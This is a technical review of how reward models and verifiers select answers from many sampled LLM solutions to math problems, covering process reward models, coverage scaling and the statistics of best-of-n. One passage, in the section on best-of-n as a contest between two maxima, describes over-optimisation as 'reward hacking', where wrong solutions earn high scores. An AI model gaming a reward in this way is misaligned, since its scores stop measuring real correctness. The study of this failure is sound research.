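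The rule for combining step scores also affects the comparison. Multiplying the scores makes sense when each one judges a single step, but Monte Carlo scores already estimate the chance of reaching a correct final answer. If a solution has a 50% chance of success after each of three steps, the product is 0.125, although the chance of success is still 0.5. Zhang and colleagues found that PRMs trained on Monte Carlo labels selected better solutions when only the last score was used, while those trained on human or judge labels did better with the product or minimum. The best-of-8 column above uses the product throughout, so it probably understates how well the Monte Carlo PRMs could select solutions.

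A PRM's best-of-n accuracy is weak evidence that it can locate mistakes, because an ORM can do almost as well in best-of-n while being much worse at locating them. Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B, an ORM that gives one score per solution, reached 68.9% in best-of-8, compared with 69.3% for the team's best PRM of that size. On ProcessBench, where the team used the ORM to score partial solutions, it reached 38.9%, compared with the PRM's 78.3%.

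### Keeping only the labels that agree

The Monte Carlo method and the model judge make different kinds of mistakes, so a label is more likely to be right when they agree. Zhang and colleagues kept a solution only if both methods placed the first error at the same step or both found no error. About 40% of the 860,000 solutions passed.

Keeping only the solutions on which the Monte Carlo method and the judge agree can make the labels more accurate. Suppose the Monte Carlo method is right on 60% of solutions and the judge on 70%, independently. Both are right on 42% of solutions and both are wrong on 12%. If both give the same wrong step in a tenth of the cases where they are wrong together, about 1% of all solutions pass the filter with a false label. The filter therefore keeps 43% of solutions, 97% of them correctly labelled. In practice, the two methods are likely to fail together on the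 hardest problems, so the kept labels would be less accurate than this and would lean towards easier problems.

In the experiment, training on the filtered data gave a much higher ProcessBench score than training on the full set of Monte Carlo labels, and about the same score as training on the judge's labels for all 860,000 solutions. Best-of-8 accuracy barely changed. The filter reduced the amount of training data but not the amount of labelling, because both methods had to label every solution first.

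On the Qwen team's data, hard and soft labels did about equally well with the 3 million solutions before filtering, when noise hid the difference between them. With the 1.5 million that remained afterwards, hard labels did substantially better in both tests. Zhang and colleagues argue that a correct step should count as correct, and that giving it a soft label of 0.375 makes it harder for the PRM to separate right from wrong. They also tried requiring more successful completions before calling a step correct, and every increase made the PRM worse. Luo and colleagues had found that soft labels worked better, with 70.1% accuracy at classifying steps against 63.3% for hard labels, so the better choice seems to depend on how clean the labels are.

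The final Qwen PRMs combined hard labels with the filter. The 7B version scored 67.6% in best-of-8, making it the first PRM of its size in the study to beat majority voting. On ProcessBench it scored 73.5%, compared with 56.5% for the PRM trained on human labels. The 72B judge that had helped label its data scored 61.2% when asked to find the errors itself. The PRM trained on that judge's unfiltered labels had scored only 46.5%, so the gain over the judge must come from the Monte Carlo check, the larger dataset or both.

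OpenAI's o1-mini, a general reasoning model from 2024, scored 87.9% without being trained as a PRM, ahead of both Qwen models. Models that judge steps more accurately could also supply better step labels. *R-PRM* (2025) still described the limited quality and quantity of step-level data as an unsolved challenge.

### Larger PRMs and more training data

Adding unfiltered Monte Carlo labels seems to stop helping before the dataset reaches a million solutions. A PRM trained on 860,000 solutions scored 40.1% on ProcessBench, compared with 28.9% for one trained on 440,000. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that more data still improves such a PRM, but the larger dataset also came from stronger models. In an earlier trial, the team had labelled six to eight solutions to each of about 500,000 problems, or at least 3 million solutions, and the resulting PRM scored 40.2%. Its best-of-8 accuracy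 was 65.5%, slightly below the 65.9% from the 860,000 dataset. More than three times the data therefore brought no visible improvement, although the mix of generators and completers also differed, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of dataset size.

In the same study, model size mattered less than label quality. Scaling the final PRM from 7B to 72B raised its ProcessBench score by 4.8 points and its best-of-8 accuracy by 1.7 points, whereas filtering the Monte Carlo labels raised a 7B PRM's ProcessBench score by 33 points.

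Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Mathematical Reasoning to Code*, varied PRM size more finely. They trained PRMs from seven Qwen2.5 models of 0.5B to 72B parameters and used each to select solutions from the same generator. Accuracy on mathematics problems rose quickly with PRM size among the smaller models, then more slowly. They describe this as diminishing returns but fit no formula to it, so they do not identify a size beyond which a larger PRM stops being worthwhile.

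During the training of a single PRM, accuracy stayed flat at first, jumped suddenly, and then rose gradually. A short trial run could therefore make a useful dataset look useless because the PRM has not trained for long enough.

To compare data sources, Chen and colleagues drew 400,000 samples each from PRM800K, Math-Shepherd and a combination of the two filtered by agreement between several models. The combined set gave the highest accuracy at every number of samples, which they attribute to both the quality and the diversity of its data. Diversity may have contributed more. The combined set had about 1.2 million samples and its two sources together had about 1.25 million, which suggests that the filter removed very little.

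A PRM trained on mathematics can also improve accuracy in programming. With a 7B code generator and eight samples per problem, a 72B math-trained PRM raised accuracy on the LiveCodeBench benchmark from 14.2% for a single sample to 22.6%. A PRM trained on code reached 18.7%, and majority voting reached 15.6%. On the MBPP+ benchmark, the code-trained PRM did slightly better than the math-trained one.

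Outcome labels are the other cheap source of data, and a study from September 2026 combines them with human step labels. Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, train a PRM to estimate two probabilities for each step: $\alpha_t$, that the step breaks a valid solution, and $\beta_t$, that it repairs a broken one. If $p_t$ is the probability that the solution is valid after step t, then

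$$p_t=p_{t-1}(1-\alpha_t)+(1-p_{t-1})\beta_t$$

Suppose a solution is valid with probability 0.9 and the next step is bad, with α = 0.9 and β = 0. The probability drops to 0.09. If the following step corrects the mistake, with α = 0.1 and β = 0.8, the probability rises back to 0.81. Since every step affects the final value, an outcome label for the whole solution also trains the estimates for earlier steps. The rule also suits long-reasoning models better than PRM800K's practice of stopping at the first error, because these models often correct themselves.

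Gan and colleagues trained a PRM on a fifth of PRM800K and, by default, three outcome-labelled solutions for each step-labelled one. They built 1.7B and 4B versions from Qwen3 models and used each to guide a search by repeatedly choosing the most promising partial solutions from a fixed 1.7B generator. Accuracy on MATH-500 was 7 to 10 points higher with the 4B PRM, depending on the breadth of the search. The gains from a larger PRM had clearly not levelled off at 1.7B, but two sizes are too few to show where they do.

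They also varied the ratio of step-labelled to outcome-labelled solutions from 1:1 to 1:9, keeping the step labels fixed. The improvement over step labels alone generally grew as outcome-labelled solutions were added, both in guided search and when the PRM supplied rewards for training a generator. Some of this gain may come from longer training. Each run made two passes over the step-labelled set and added outcome-labelled solutions to match the ratio, so the 1:9 run processed five times as many examples as the 1:1 run.

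Removing one kind of label at a time had very different effects on the three tests of the 4B PRM:

| Training labels | Best-of-n | Guided search | ProcessBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step labels only | 72.0% | 59.7% | 58.3% |
| Outcome labels only | 74.2% | 69.5% | 56.2% |
| Both | 74.4% | 72.2% | 65.8% |

For best-of-n, outcome labels alone did almost as well as outcome and step labels together. On ProcessBench, dropping the step labels lowered the score by 9.6 points, more than dropping the outcome labels did, even though three times as many solutions had outcome labels as had step labels. The first row used only a fifth of PRM800K, so the full set of human labels might have narrowed its deficit in selection and search.

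## Ten thousand samples per problem and the limits of selection

The largest search in the verifier studies above used 3,200 solutions per problem, and most used far fewer. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) drew 10,000 per problem and compared the generator's coverage with the accuracy of common selection methods. With 10,000 samples, an 8B Llama-3 model produced at least one right answer to 126 of 128 MATH problems, but the selection method that gained most from the extra samples returned the right answer to only 53. The experiment used a general reward model as its scorer, so it doesn't show where a verifier trained on mathematics would stop improving.

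### Coverage up to 10,000 samples

Brown and colleagues randomly selected 128 test problems from each of GSM8K and MATH. Llama-3 models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters each generated 10,000 independent solutions per problem at temperature 0.6, using a prompt with five worked examples.

The same pool of solutions also gives the coverage at smaller budgets. If C of the N solutions to a problem are right, the chance that k of them, drawn without repetition, include at least one right solution is

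$$1-\binom{N-C}{k}\Big/\binom{N}{k}$$

If 100 of the 10,000 solutions to a problem are correct, a random set of k = 100 has about a 64% chance of including at least one correct solution. Averaging this probability over the problems gives a steadier estimate than checking one particular set of 100 solutions for each problem.

For the 8B model on MATH, coverage rose from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.44% with 10,000, or by about 20 problems. Brown and colleagues found that a simple formula often describes such curves. They modelled the logarithm of coverage c as a power of the number of samples k:

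$$\log c\approx a k^{b},\qquad\text{so}\qquad c\approx\exp(a k^{b})$$

The constants a and b are fitted, and both are negative when coverage rises towards 100%. The two MATH figures above would give a ≈ −2.2 and b ≈ −0.54, which puts coverage at about 95% with 1,000 samples. When c is close to 1, −log c is nearly the share of problems still unsolved, so with these constants each tenfold increase in samples cuts that share by about 70%. Brown and colleagues fitted each curve to about 40 points, so their constants may differ from this two-point estimate.

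It may seem odd that the unsolved share shrinks as a power of k, because for any single problem the chance of failure, $(1-p)^k$, shrinks exponentially. The power law comes from averaging over problems of different difficulty. If p were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average chance of failure would be

$$\int_0^1(1-p)^k\,dp=\frac{1}{k+1}$$

The easy problems quickly stop contributing to the average, so at large k it depends almost entirely on problems with very small p. The decline is slower on a benchmark with more of these hard problems, as with the power of −0.54 above.

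Brown and colleagues say their law is less exact than the laws that relate training compute to a model's loss. The 8B model's curve on a set of formal proofs clearly departs from it. They also noticed that, on a logarithmic horizontal axis, models from the same family have curves of similar shape, shifted sideways. Raising coverage from one level to another therefore requires increasing the number of samples by about the same factor for each model in the family.

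Even very weak models reach high coverage. Pythia-160M, which has 160 million parameters, increased its coverage on MATH from 0.27% with one sample to 57% with 10,000. Some of this increase probably comes from guessing, since many MATH answers are small whole numbers and coverage counts any solution with the right final answer.

### What the selection methods recovered

The study tried majority voting, best-of-n and weighted voting on the same solutions, with scores from ArmoRM, an 8-billion-parameter reward model. Accuracy rose with all three methods, then levelled off at around 100 samples. The paper's abstract puts the plateau at several hundred.

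For the 8B model on MATH, the largest gain by any of the three methods between 100 and 10,000 samples was from 40.50% to 41.41%, or about one more problem solved. Coverage grew by about 20 problems over the same range. With all 10,000 samples, the method with the largest gain failed on 73 problems for which the generator had produced the right answer at least once.

With 128 test problems, an accuracy near 41% has a standard error of more than 4 points, so the level of the plateau is uncertain. Its flatness is less uncertain because the same problems appear at every budget. Brown and colleagues averaged over 100 random subsets at each budget, but a subset of 10,000 is the whole pool. The last point on the best-of-n curve therefore depends on one top-scoring solution per problem.

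Selecting a correct solution is not difficult when a program can check each one. In software repair, where test suites checked the attempts, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of issues with one attempt and 56% with 250. In the mathematics experiments, a program measured coverage by comparing final answers with the reference answers, but the selection methods could not use those references.

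The selection methods may have missed the rare correct answers because those answers were lucky guesses, with nothing in the reasoning to mark them as correct. To test this, Brown and colleagues read 105 solutions in which the 8B model had reached the reference answer to a GSM8K problem, three for each problem they chose.

| Share of samples with the reference answer | Solutions read | Sound reasoning | Unsound reasoning | Wrong reference answer |
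|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10% | 15 | 11 | 1 | 3 |
| 10–25% | 30 | 27 | 3 | 0 |
| 25–75% | 30 | 28 | 2 | 0 |
| 75–100% | 30 | 30 | 0 | 0 |

Of the 105 solutions, 96 had sound reasoning, including 11 of the 12 valid ones on the hardest problems. A good verifier would therefore have had soundly reasoned solutions to select. However, the check covers only GSM8K, and the result for the hardest group is based on only four problems. Using ProcessBench, Zheng and colleagues found that solutions with right answers more often contain a wrong step on MATH than on GSM8K. MATH is also where the gap between coverage and selection was widest for the 8B model.

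The three remaining solutions belong to a problem about a man betting on horses. He loses $5, wins $11, and then loses 1.5 times what he just won, which is $16.50. The benchmark's solution mistakenly uses $15, so it gives the average loss as $3 instead of $3.50. The 8B model sometimes made a mistake that led to $3, which was scored as correct. The 70B model never gave that answer in 10,000 attempts, so this was the only GSM8K problem in the sample that counted as unsolved for it.

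### A general reward model as the scorer

The main objection to treating the plateau as evidence about verifiers is that Brown and colleagues used ArmoRM, a general reward model built to predict which responses people prefer. It was not trained specifically to judge mathematical solutions. They chose it because it ranked highly on the reasoning part of RewardBench, a leaderboard for reward models.

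A later experiment suggests that ArmoRM is a poor choice for picking a single solution. In *Majority of the Bests* (2025), Rakhsha, Madan and colleagues used it with Llama-3.1-8B on MATH-500. Best-of-128 scored 51.55%, nine points below majority voting over the same number of samples.

With verifiers trained on mathematics, selection has kept improving at larger sample counts. Drawing more samples helped the 6B verifiers of 2021 up to about 400 samples on GSM8K. The PRM trained on 800,000 human step labels had a lead over majority voting that was still growing at 1,860 samples. These two experiments and the Llama experiment all used different generators, problems and verifiers, so we cannot tell how much of the difference comes from training on mathematics. But the results rule out 100 samples as a general limit on selection. None of these mathematics-trained verifiers was tested with 10,000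 samples per problem, so their gains may still plateau at a higher count.

The objection applies only to best-of-n and weighted voting. Majority voting uses no scorer, and its plateau has a mathematical cause.

### Why majority voting levels off

With enough samples, majority voting settles on the generator's most common answer, whether or not it is right. On most problems this happens early. Suppose the right answer has a probability of 30% and the most common wrong answer 20%. Under a normal approximation, the right answer gets more votes than the wrong one about 92% of the time with 100 samples, and almost always with 1,000. If the probabilities are 30% and 25%, it does so about 75% and 98% of the time. Beyond a few hundred samples, only near-ties change much. Some of these settle on the wrong answer, so the benchmark's total can stay nearly flat while the majority answers to a few problems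 are still changing.

Coverage grows in this range because of a different group of problems, those the model rarely solves. If the right answer has a probability of 0.5%, 100 samples contain it 39% of the time, and 10,000 samples contain about 50 copies. Those copies win the vote only if every wrong answer appears less often, which is unusual when a model repeats the same mistakes. Majority voting therefore cannot select most of the right answers that first appear between 100 and 10,000 samples.

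Making the samples more varied doesn't remove this limit. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference*, varied the prompt from one sample to the next, for example by suggesting different approaches. Relevant variations raised the chance that at least one sample was right, but the researchers identify majority voting as a case where diversity doesn't help.

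### Best-of-n as a contest between two maxima

Best-of-n can use a right answer that appears only once, provided that the scorer ranks it first. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, work out when this happens. If a single sample is right with probability p, best-of-n succeeds when the highest score among the roughly np right solutions exceeds the highest score among the roughly n(1 − p) wrong ones.

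The effect of a second sample depends on ordinary comparisons. Let q be the probability that a random right solution outscores a random wrong one. With two samples, best-of-n succeeds if both are right, or if one is right and it outscores the other. The probability of success is therefore

$$S_2=p^2+2p(1-p)q$$

Since one sample succeeds with probability $S_1=p$, the change is

$$S_2-S_1=p(1-p)(2q-1)$$

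The second sample helps exactly when q is above one half. When n is large, typical solutions no longer matter, and the result depends on the upper tails of the two score distributions, meaning how often each group produces exceptionally high scores. These two conditions can point in different directions, which gives four typical patterns:

| Second sample | Group with the higher maximum at large n | Typical accuracy as n grows |
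|---|---|---|
| Helps | Right solutions | Rises throughout |
| Hurts | Right solutions | Falls, then recovers |
| Helps | Wrong solutions | Rises, then falls |
| Hurts | Wrong solutions | Falls throughout |

The third pattern is over-optimisation. Yano and colleagues call it reward hacking, a term for getting a high score without doing what the score is meant to measure.

Normal distributions make the conditions concrete. Suppose that right solutions to a problem have scores with mean $\mu_c$ and standard deviation $\sigma_c$, and that wrong solutions have mean $\mu_w$ and standard deviation $\sigma_w$. The probability that a right solution outscores a wrong one is then

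$$q=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_c-\mu_w}{\sqrt{\sigma_c^2+\sigma_w^2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. This exceeds one half when $\mu_c>\mu_w$, so the means decide whether the second sample helps.

For large n, we need the size of the maximum. The chance that a normally distributed score lies more than t standard deviations above its mean falls roughly as $e^{-t^2/2}$. Among m scores, we expect about one to exceed the level at which this chance is 1/m. Solving $e^{-t^2/2}=1/m$ gives $t=\sqrt{2\log m}$, so the maximum is approximately

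$$\mu+\sigma\sqrt{2\log m}$$

For m = 100, the maximum is about 3.0 standard deviations above the mean, and for m = 10,000 it is about 4.3. Both figures are somewhat too high because the approximation leaves out smaller terms.

The square root keeps growing with m, although slowly, so a group with the larger standard deviation eventually has the higher maximum even if its mean is lower. Best-of-n is therefore over-optimised, first improving and then declining, when

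$$\mu_c>\mu_w\quad\text{and}\quad\sigma_w>\sigma_c$$

A reward model can rank most pairs of solutions correctly and still fail in this way if its scores vary more for wrong solutions than for right ones, so that a few wrong solutions get very high scores.

Even when the right solutions have the larger standard deviation, an imperfect scorer makes progress slow. A perfect checker's chance of failure on one problem falls approximately as $e^{-np}$. Under normal scores, the failure rate of best-of-n falls only as a power of n. Yano and colleagues derive the leading term

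$$n^{-\left((\sigma_c/\sigma_w)^2-1\right)}$$

multiplied by factors that change more slowly. If the standard deviation for right solutions is 1.2 times that for wrong ones, the exponent is −0.44. Ignoring those other factors, halving the failure rate then takes almost five times as many samples.

### Where more samples begin to hurt

In the over-optimised case, the maximum among wrong solutions catches up with the maximum among right ones when

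$$\mu_c+\sigma_c\sqrt{2\log n}=\mu_w+\sigma_w\sqrt{2\log n}$$

Solving for n gives the crossover scale

$$n^\star=\exp\!\left(\frac{(\mu_c-\mu_w)^2}{2(\sigma_w-\sigma_c)^2}\right)$$

With a difference in means of 1 and a difference in standard deviations of 0.3, n* is about 259 samples. n* falls to about 23 if the difference in standard deviations is 0.4, and rises to about 268,000 if it is 0.2. Small errors in estimating the scores can therefore change the predicted crossover by orders of magnitude.

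Yano and colleagues call n* a leading-order scale, not the exact number of samples that maximises accuracy. One reason is that the equation uses n on both sides instead of np and n(1 − p). When half of the samples are right, restoring p doubles the first figure above to about 517. When only a tenth are right and the standard deviations are 1 and 1.3, the corrected equation has no solution, because the approximate maximum for wrong solutions is higher than for right ones at every n. Best-of-n can still improve on a single sample in that case.

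Accuracy also peaks at a different point from the crossover. With p = 0.5, means of 1 and 0, and standard deviations of 1 and 1.3, a rough calculation puts the peak at ten to twenty samples, with an accuracy of about 70%. At 259 samples, accuracy has dropped to about 63%, which is still better than with one sample. The formula is more useful for judging whether over-optimisation is likely within a given budget than for choosing the budget.

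In simulations with normally distributed scores, Yano and colleagues observed all four patterns and reported that n* agreed well with the best number of samples. Those simulations test the mathematics but not whether real reward models produce such scores.

### How well real scores fit the theory

Yano and colleagues ran that test on the 10,000-sample pools from *Large Language Monkeys*. They covered 2,878 problem-generator pairs, including GSM8K, MATH, programming and formal proofs, and scored the solutions with six newer reward models. These six are also general reward models, so the objection to ArmoRM applies to them too.

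The averages appeared to support the theory. The researchers tabulated scores from six reward models on three benchmark-generator pairings, giving 18 combinations. Correct solutions had the higher mean score in all 18, and incorrect solutions had the larger variance in 16. Among individual cases, about 71% met both conditions for over-optimisation. Based on the published shares, about 18% fall under steady improvement, 10% under steady decline and 1% under delayed recovery.

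With all four reward models in the table below, overall accuracy rose as the number of samples increased to 8,192. If the normal theory were accurate at these budgets, we might expect accuracy to fall. The three right-hand columns cover only the cases that Yano and colleagues identified as over-optimised.

| Reward model | All cases, n = 32 | All cases, n = 128 | All cases, n = 8,192 | Over-optimised, n = 32 | Over-optimised, n = 8,192 | Over-optimised, up to 8,192 with early stopping |
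|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen3-1.7B | 32.6% | 34.3% | 37.3% | 15.8% | 3.7% | 7.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen3-4B | 33.1% | 34.7% | 37.5% | 25.2% | 17.9% | 20.0% |
| Skywork-Qwen3-8B | 33.5% | 35.4% | 39.5% | 15.7% | 4.9% | 8.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-RM-RB2 | 31.5% | 32.5% | 34.3% | 19.0% | 5.7% | 11.6% |

These results also show that accuracy does not always plateau at 100 samples. With the Skywork 8B model, it rose by about 4 points between 128 and 8,192 samples, so even a general reward model can benefit from thousands of samples. However, the figures pool several tasks and many generators, some of them very weak, so they do not show how much Llama-3-8B gained on MATH.

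The total can rise even when over-optimisation occurs on many individual problems, because gains on other problems can outweigh the losses. For some problems, the crossover may also lie beyond 8,192 samples. A third explanation is that the larger variance of wrong solutions often comes from low scores. On GSM8K with Llama-3-8B, all six reward models gave wrong solutions a longer tail of low scores than of high ones. A few solutions with very low scores increase the variance, but best-of-n never selects them. Normal distributions don't have this problem because both tails are equally long.

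The normal distribution was a poor fit in many cases. Yano and colleagues tested it on MATH solutions by Pythia-12B, and it passed a standard goodness-of-fit test less than half the time. For the Skywork 8B model, it passed on 41% of problems for right solutions and 8.6% for wrong ones. Skewed distributions fit better. The formula for n* assumes a normal distribution, but the general argument about maxima does not.

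The right-hand columns of the table show a more practical test. Yano and colleagues designed a rule that stops sampling when it predicts over-optimisation. It fits a mixture of two normal distributions to the scores so far, treats the one with the higher mean as the scores of correct solutions, and estimates n* without using the correct answers. Sampling stops once the number of samples exceeds that estimate, but never before 32.

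In the over-optimised cases, the rule recovered only part of the loss. With the Llama-based reward model, accuracy at the largest budget was 11.6% with the rule and 5.7% without it, but stopping at 32 samples would have given 19.0%. The rule therefore often stopped too late or not at all. Across all cases, it used 21% to 32% fewer samples at the largest budget and changed accuracy by between −0.1 and +0.7 points, so its main benefit was reduced sampling.

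The steep decline in the over-optimised cases is weaker evidence than it looks. Yano and colleagues selected those cases because over-optimisation occurred in them. Each simulated set of 8,192 solutions also came from a pool of only 10,000, so most sets contained the same top-scoring solution. If that solution was wrong, nearly every simulation failed. A new pool might have had a different top-scoring solution.

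### Voting among the winners of small samples

Best-of-n can fail when the reward model overrates a single solution, which suggests a compromise between best-of-n and voting. Rakhsha and colleagues observed that best-of-n often has a substantial chance of returning the right answer without being reliable. For Qwen2.5-3B with ArmoRM, the success rate of best-of-64 was between 10% and 90% on about 175 of 500 multiple-choice mathematics problems.

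More samples don't necessarily remove this randomness. Suppose that a score x is c times as likely to be exceeded by a right solution as by a wrong one, and that this ratio holds for ever higher x. Rakhsha and colleagues prove that the success rate of best-of-n then approaches

$$\frac{cp}{1-p+cp}$$

With p = 0.3 and c = 3, the limit is 56%. If scores are normally distributed, an intermediate limit like this occurs only when right and wrong solutions have identical score distributions, but other distributions can produce one more easily. If best-of-n returns the right answer 56% of the time, that answer is its most common output, so a vote over many repetitions of best-of-n would almost always be right.

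Repeating best-of-n with new samples would be expensive. Majority of the Bests instead uses bootstrapping, a statistical method that draws repeatedly from data already collected:

1. Sample N solutions and score them once.
2. Draw m of these solutions at random, with repetition allowed, and note the answer of the highest-scoring one.
3. Repeat the draw many times and return the answer that wins most often.

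The program doesn't have to simulate the draws. Rank the N solutions from the lowest score (k = 1) to the highest (k = N). The solution with rank k wins a draw if all m selected solutions have rank k or below and at least one has rank k exactly. The probability of this is

$$\left(\frac{k}{N}\right)^m-\left(\frac{k-1}{N}\right)^m$$

Adding up these probabilities for each answer gives the result of infinitely many draws. The method is therefore a weighted vote in which the weights depend on rank, so the size of a solution's lead doesn't matter.

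Suppose five solutions, ranked from highest to lowest score, give the answers 14, 12, 12, 12 and 14. With m = 2, their weights are 0.36, 0.28, 0.20, 0.12 and 0.04, so 12 wins by 0.60 to 0.40. With m = 5, the top solution has a weight of 0.67, so 14 wins. Setting m = 1 gives every solution the same weight, which is majority voting, and a very large m gives best-of-n.

The choice of m therefore matters at the extremes. If m equals N, the top solution appears in about 63% of the draws and wins each of them. Rakhsha and colleagues either set m to the square root of N or chose it automatically, using a value at which small changes in m barely affect the distribution of winners. The two versions performed similarly. With N = 128 and m = 11, the top solution has about 8% of the weight, so one overrated solution cannot decide the result alone.

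The results on MATH-500 with 128 samples, using the version that chooses m automatically, were:

| Reward model | Generator | Majority voting | Best-of-n | Weighted voting | Majority of the Bests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM | Llama-3.1-8B | 60.65% | 51.55% | 62.90% | 62.90% |
| ArmoRM | Gemma-2-9B | 52.90% | 52.20% | 53.85% | 56.15% |
| ArmoRM | Qwen2.5-3B | 66.40% | 60.60% | 67.10% | 68.50% |
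| GRM | Llama-3.1-8B | 60.65% | 56.65% | 63.55% | 64.30% |
| GRM | Gemma-2-9B | 52.90% | 54.95% | 56.15% | 57.45% |
| GRM | Qwen2.5-3B | 66.40% | 63.95% | 67.45% | 69.95% |

Majority of the Bests beat best-of-n in all six combinations, by 2.5 to 11.35 points, and in 25 of the 30 combinations across five benchmarks. Its advantage over weighted voting is much smaller, ranging from 0 to 2.5 points in the table and averaging about 1.4. It improved most on best-of-n with Llama-3.1-8B and ArmoRM, but there it only tied weighted voting, so most of the benefit in that case came from voting at all.

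Rakhsha and colleagues generated 512 solutions per question in these experiments, so they did not test the method on pools of thousands. At that scale, it may also fail to recover correct answers that majority voting misses. With 10,000 solutions and m = 100, a right answer that appears once carries about 1% of the weight even if it has the highest score. It would lose to any wrong answer with several high-scoring copies, whereas best-of-n would return it. Rakhsha and colleagues found the same weakness at smaller budgets, where reducing the number of solutions in each comparison from N to m lowered accuracy most on problems where the scorer was accurate but the generator was rarely right.

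## Trained verifiers against majority voting as the generator grows stronger

In Li and colleagues' GSM8K results from 2022, the verifier helped less as the generator improved. Weighting votes by the verifier's scores beat majority voting by 9.3 points with GPT-3 but by only 2.3 points with code-davinci-002. In later comparisons with long-reasoning models, which write thousands of words of reasoning before they answer, weighted voting usually still adds a few points over majority voting. Best-of-n tends to do no better than majority voting with these models and sometimes does much worse.

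### One verifier for four sizes of generator

Montgomery, Tan and colleagues kept one verifier fixed and varied the generator's size in *Budget-Aware Test-Time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (2025). The generators were four Qwen models of 1.5, 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on reasoning written by its larger model R1. The verifier started as a copy of the smallest generator. It is a discriminative ORM, which reads a solution once and outputs a score without writing a critique.

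For training data, the team took 32,000 problems from NuminaMath, a collection of school and olympiad problems, and collected one solution to each problem from each of ten reasoning models. A program checked the final answers. The team dropped every problem on which all ten solutions were right or all were wrong, and trained the verifier on 11,420 of the remaining problems. The verifier saw only the write-up at the end of each solution. A version that also read the long reasoning preceding the write-up chose worse answers under every selection rule.

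The training objective compares right solutions with wrong ones. If the verifier gives a right solution the score $r_i$ and a wrong one the score $r_j$, that pair contributes a loss of

$$-\log\sigma(r_i-r_j)$$

A right solution that scores 2 points above a wrong one incurs a loss of 0.13, and one that scores 1 point below incurs a loss of 1.31. Six right and four wrong solutions to a problem give 24 right-wrong pairs. This loss depends only on differences between scores, so a second term keeps the scores from drifting away from zero.

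The verifier was trained on solutions from ten models, including all four generators. This test therefore favours the verifier, because its training data included solutions in each generator's style.

### Penalising answers with few votes

The team compared majority voting with best-of-n, weighted voting and a rule called pessimistic verification. The last of these gives each answer a the value

$$\bar r_a-\alpha\,\frac{\ln n}{n_a+1}$$

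where $\bar r_a$ is the average score of the samples that give the answer, $n_a$ is their number and α sets the size of the penalty. With α = 0, the answer with the best average score wins, even if only one sample gives it. With a very large α, the rule becomes majority voting. Montgomery and colleagues used α = 0.5, which worked well on held-out problems.

Suppose that 20 of 32 samples give the answer 12 with an average score of 0.6, and 8 give the answer 14 with an average score of 0.9. Weighted voting returns 12, by 12.0 to 7.2, while pessimistic verification, which penalizes answers with fewer samples more heavily, returns 14, by 0.71 to 0.52. If only two samples had given 14, its penalty would have risen from 0.19 to 0.58 and 12 would have won. Pessimistic verification can therefore overturn a clear majority, but not when only one or two samples support the other answer.

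### Accuracy by number of samples and generator size

With the 32B generator and 32 samples per problem, the results were:

| Selection rule | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveBench Math |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sample | 67.0% | 51.9% | 62.1% |
| Majority voting | 83.4% | 66.6% | 67.0% |
| Best-of-n | 79.1% | 60.8% | 64.1% |
| Weighted voting | 85.6% | 68.8% | 67.5% |
| Pessimistic verification | 85.5% | 69.1% | 67.8% |

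Best-of-n, weighted voting and pessimistic verification all used the same verifier, but best-of-n scored 3 to 6 points below majority voting. On AIME 2024, its accuracy soon stopped rising as samples were added and then fell, showing the over-optimisation seen in earlier experiments. Weighted voting and pessimistic verification kept improving and stayed 2.2 to 5.6 points ahead of majority voting from 2 to 128 samples. With four samples, they reached 79.7%, a lead of 3.7 points.

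Generator size had little effect on how the rules compared. Larger generators were more accurate under every rule, with diminishing gains, and the two rules that combine votes with scores beat majority voting at all four sizes. Best-of-n was slightly less accurate than majority voting with few samples and much less accurate with many. The team also weakened the 32B generator by cutting off its reasoning at lengths from 0 to 16,384 tokens, and the two combined rules still beat majority voting at every cutoff.

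Each AIME set has 30 problems, so a single problem that one rule always solves and another never solves is worth 3.3 points, more than the lead on either exam in the table. Montgomery and colleagues give error margins of about half a point, but these cover only the random choice of samples. The better evidence is that the lead recurs across benchmarks. On GPQA, a set of graduate science questions, pessimistic verification scored 2.1 points more than majority voting.

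This is the opposite of what Lightman and colleagues found in 2023, when best-of-n did not need to be combined with voting. Their verifier was as large as its generator, whereas the verifier here had a twentieth of the 32B generator's parameters.

### The room for gain

A verifier can improve on majority voting only on problems where a right answer is among the samples but loses the vote. The share of such problems, which is coverage minus majority-voting accuracy, is the largest possible gain. Where the majority is already right, the verifier can only match it or do worse. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (Ma and Zhang, 2026) therefore counts rescues, which turn a wrong majority answer into a right one, separately from regressions, which turn a right one into a wrong one.

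Let C be coverage and M the accuracy of majority voting. If a verifier rescues a share r of the right answers that lost the vote and overturns a share d of the right majorities, accuracy changes by

$$r\,(C-M)-d\,M$$

The table applies this to four hypothetical generators on 100 problems. It assumes that the verifier picks the correct answer in a third of the cases where the majority is wrong but a correct answer was sampled, and that it replaces a correct majority answer with a wrong one 2% of the time.

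| Generator | Majority right (M) | Coverage (C) | Room for gain | Rescues | Regressions | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 40 | 76 | 36 | 12 | 0.8 | +11.2 |
| Medium | 70 | 88 | 18 | 6 | 1.4 | +4.6 |
| Strong | 90 | 96 | 6 | 2 | 1.8 | +0.2 |
| Very strong | 95 | 98 | 3 | 1 | 1.9 | −0.9 |

The same verifier adds 11 points for the weak generator but slightly lowers accuracy for the very strong one. The verifier breaks even only if r is at least M/(C − M) times d. This ratio is 1.1 for the weak generator, 15 for the strong one and 32 for the very strong one. The possible gain is also small when coverage is very low, since a verifier can add at most 10 points to a generator with 10% coverage.

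This arithmetic hurts best-of-n most because a single overrated solution can overturn even a nearly unanimous vote. In weighted voting, an answer with 20 votes loses to one with 10 only if its average score is less than half as high. Weighted voting therefore overturns mostly close votes, and its regressions stay rare.

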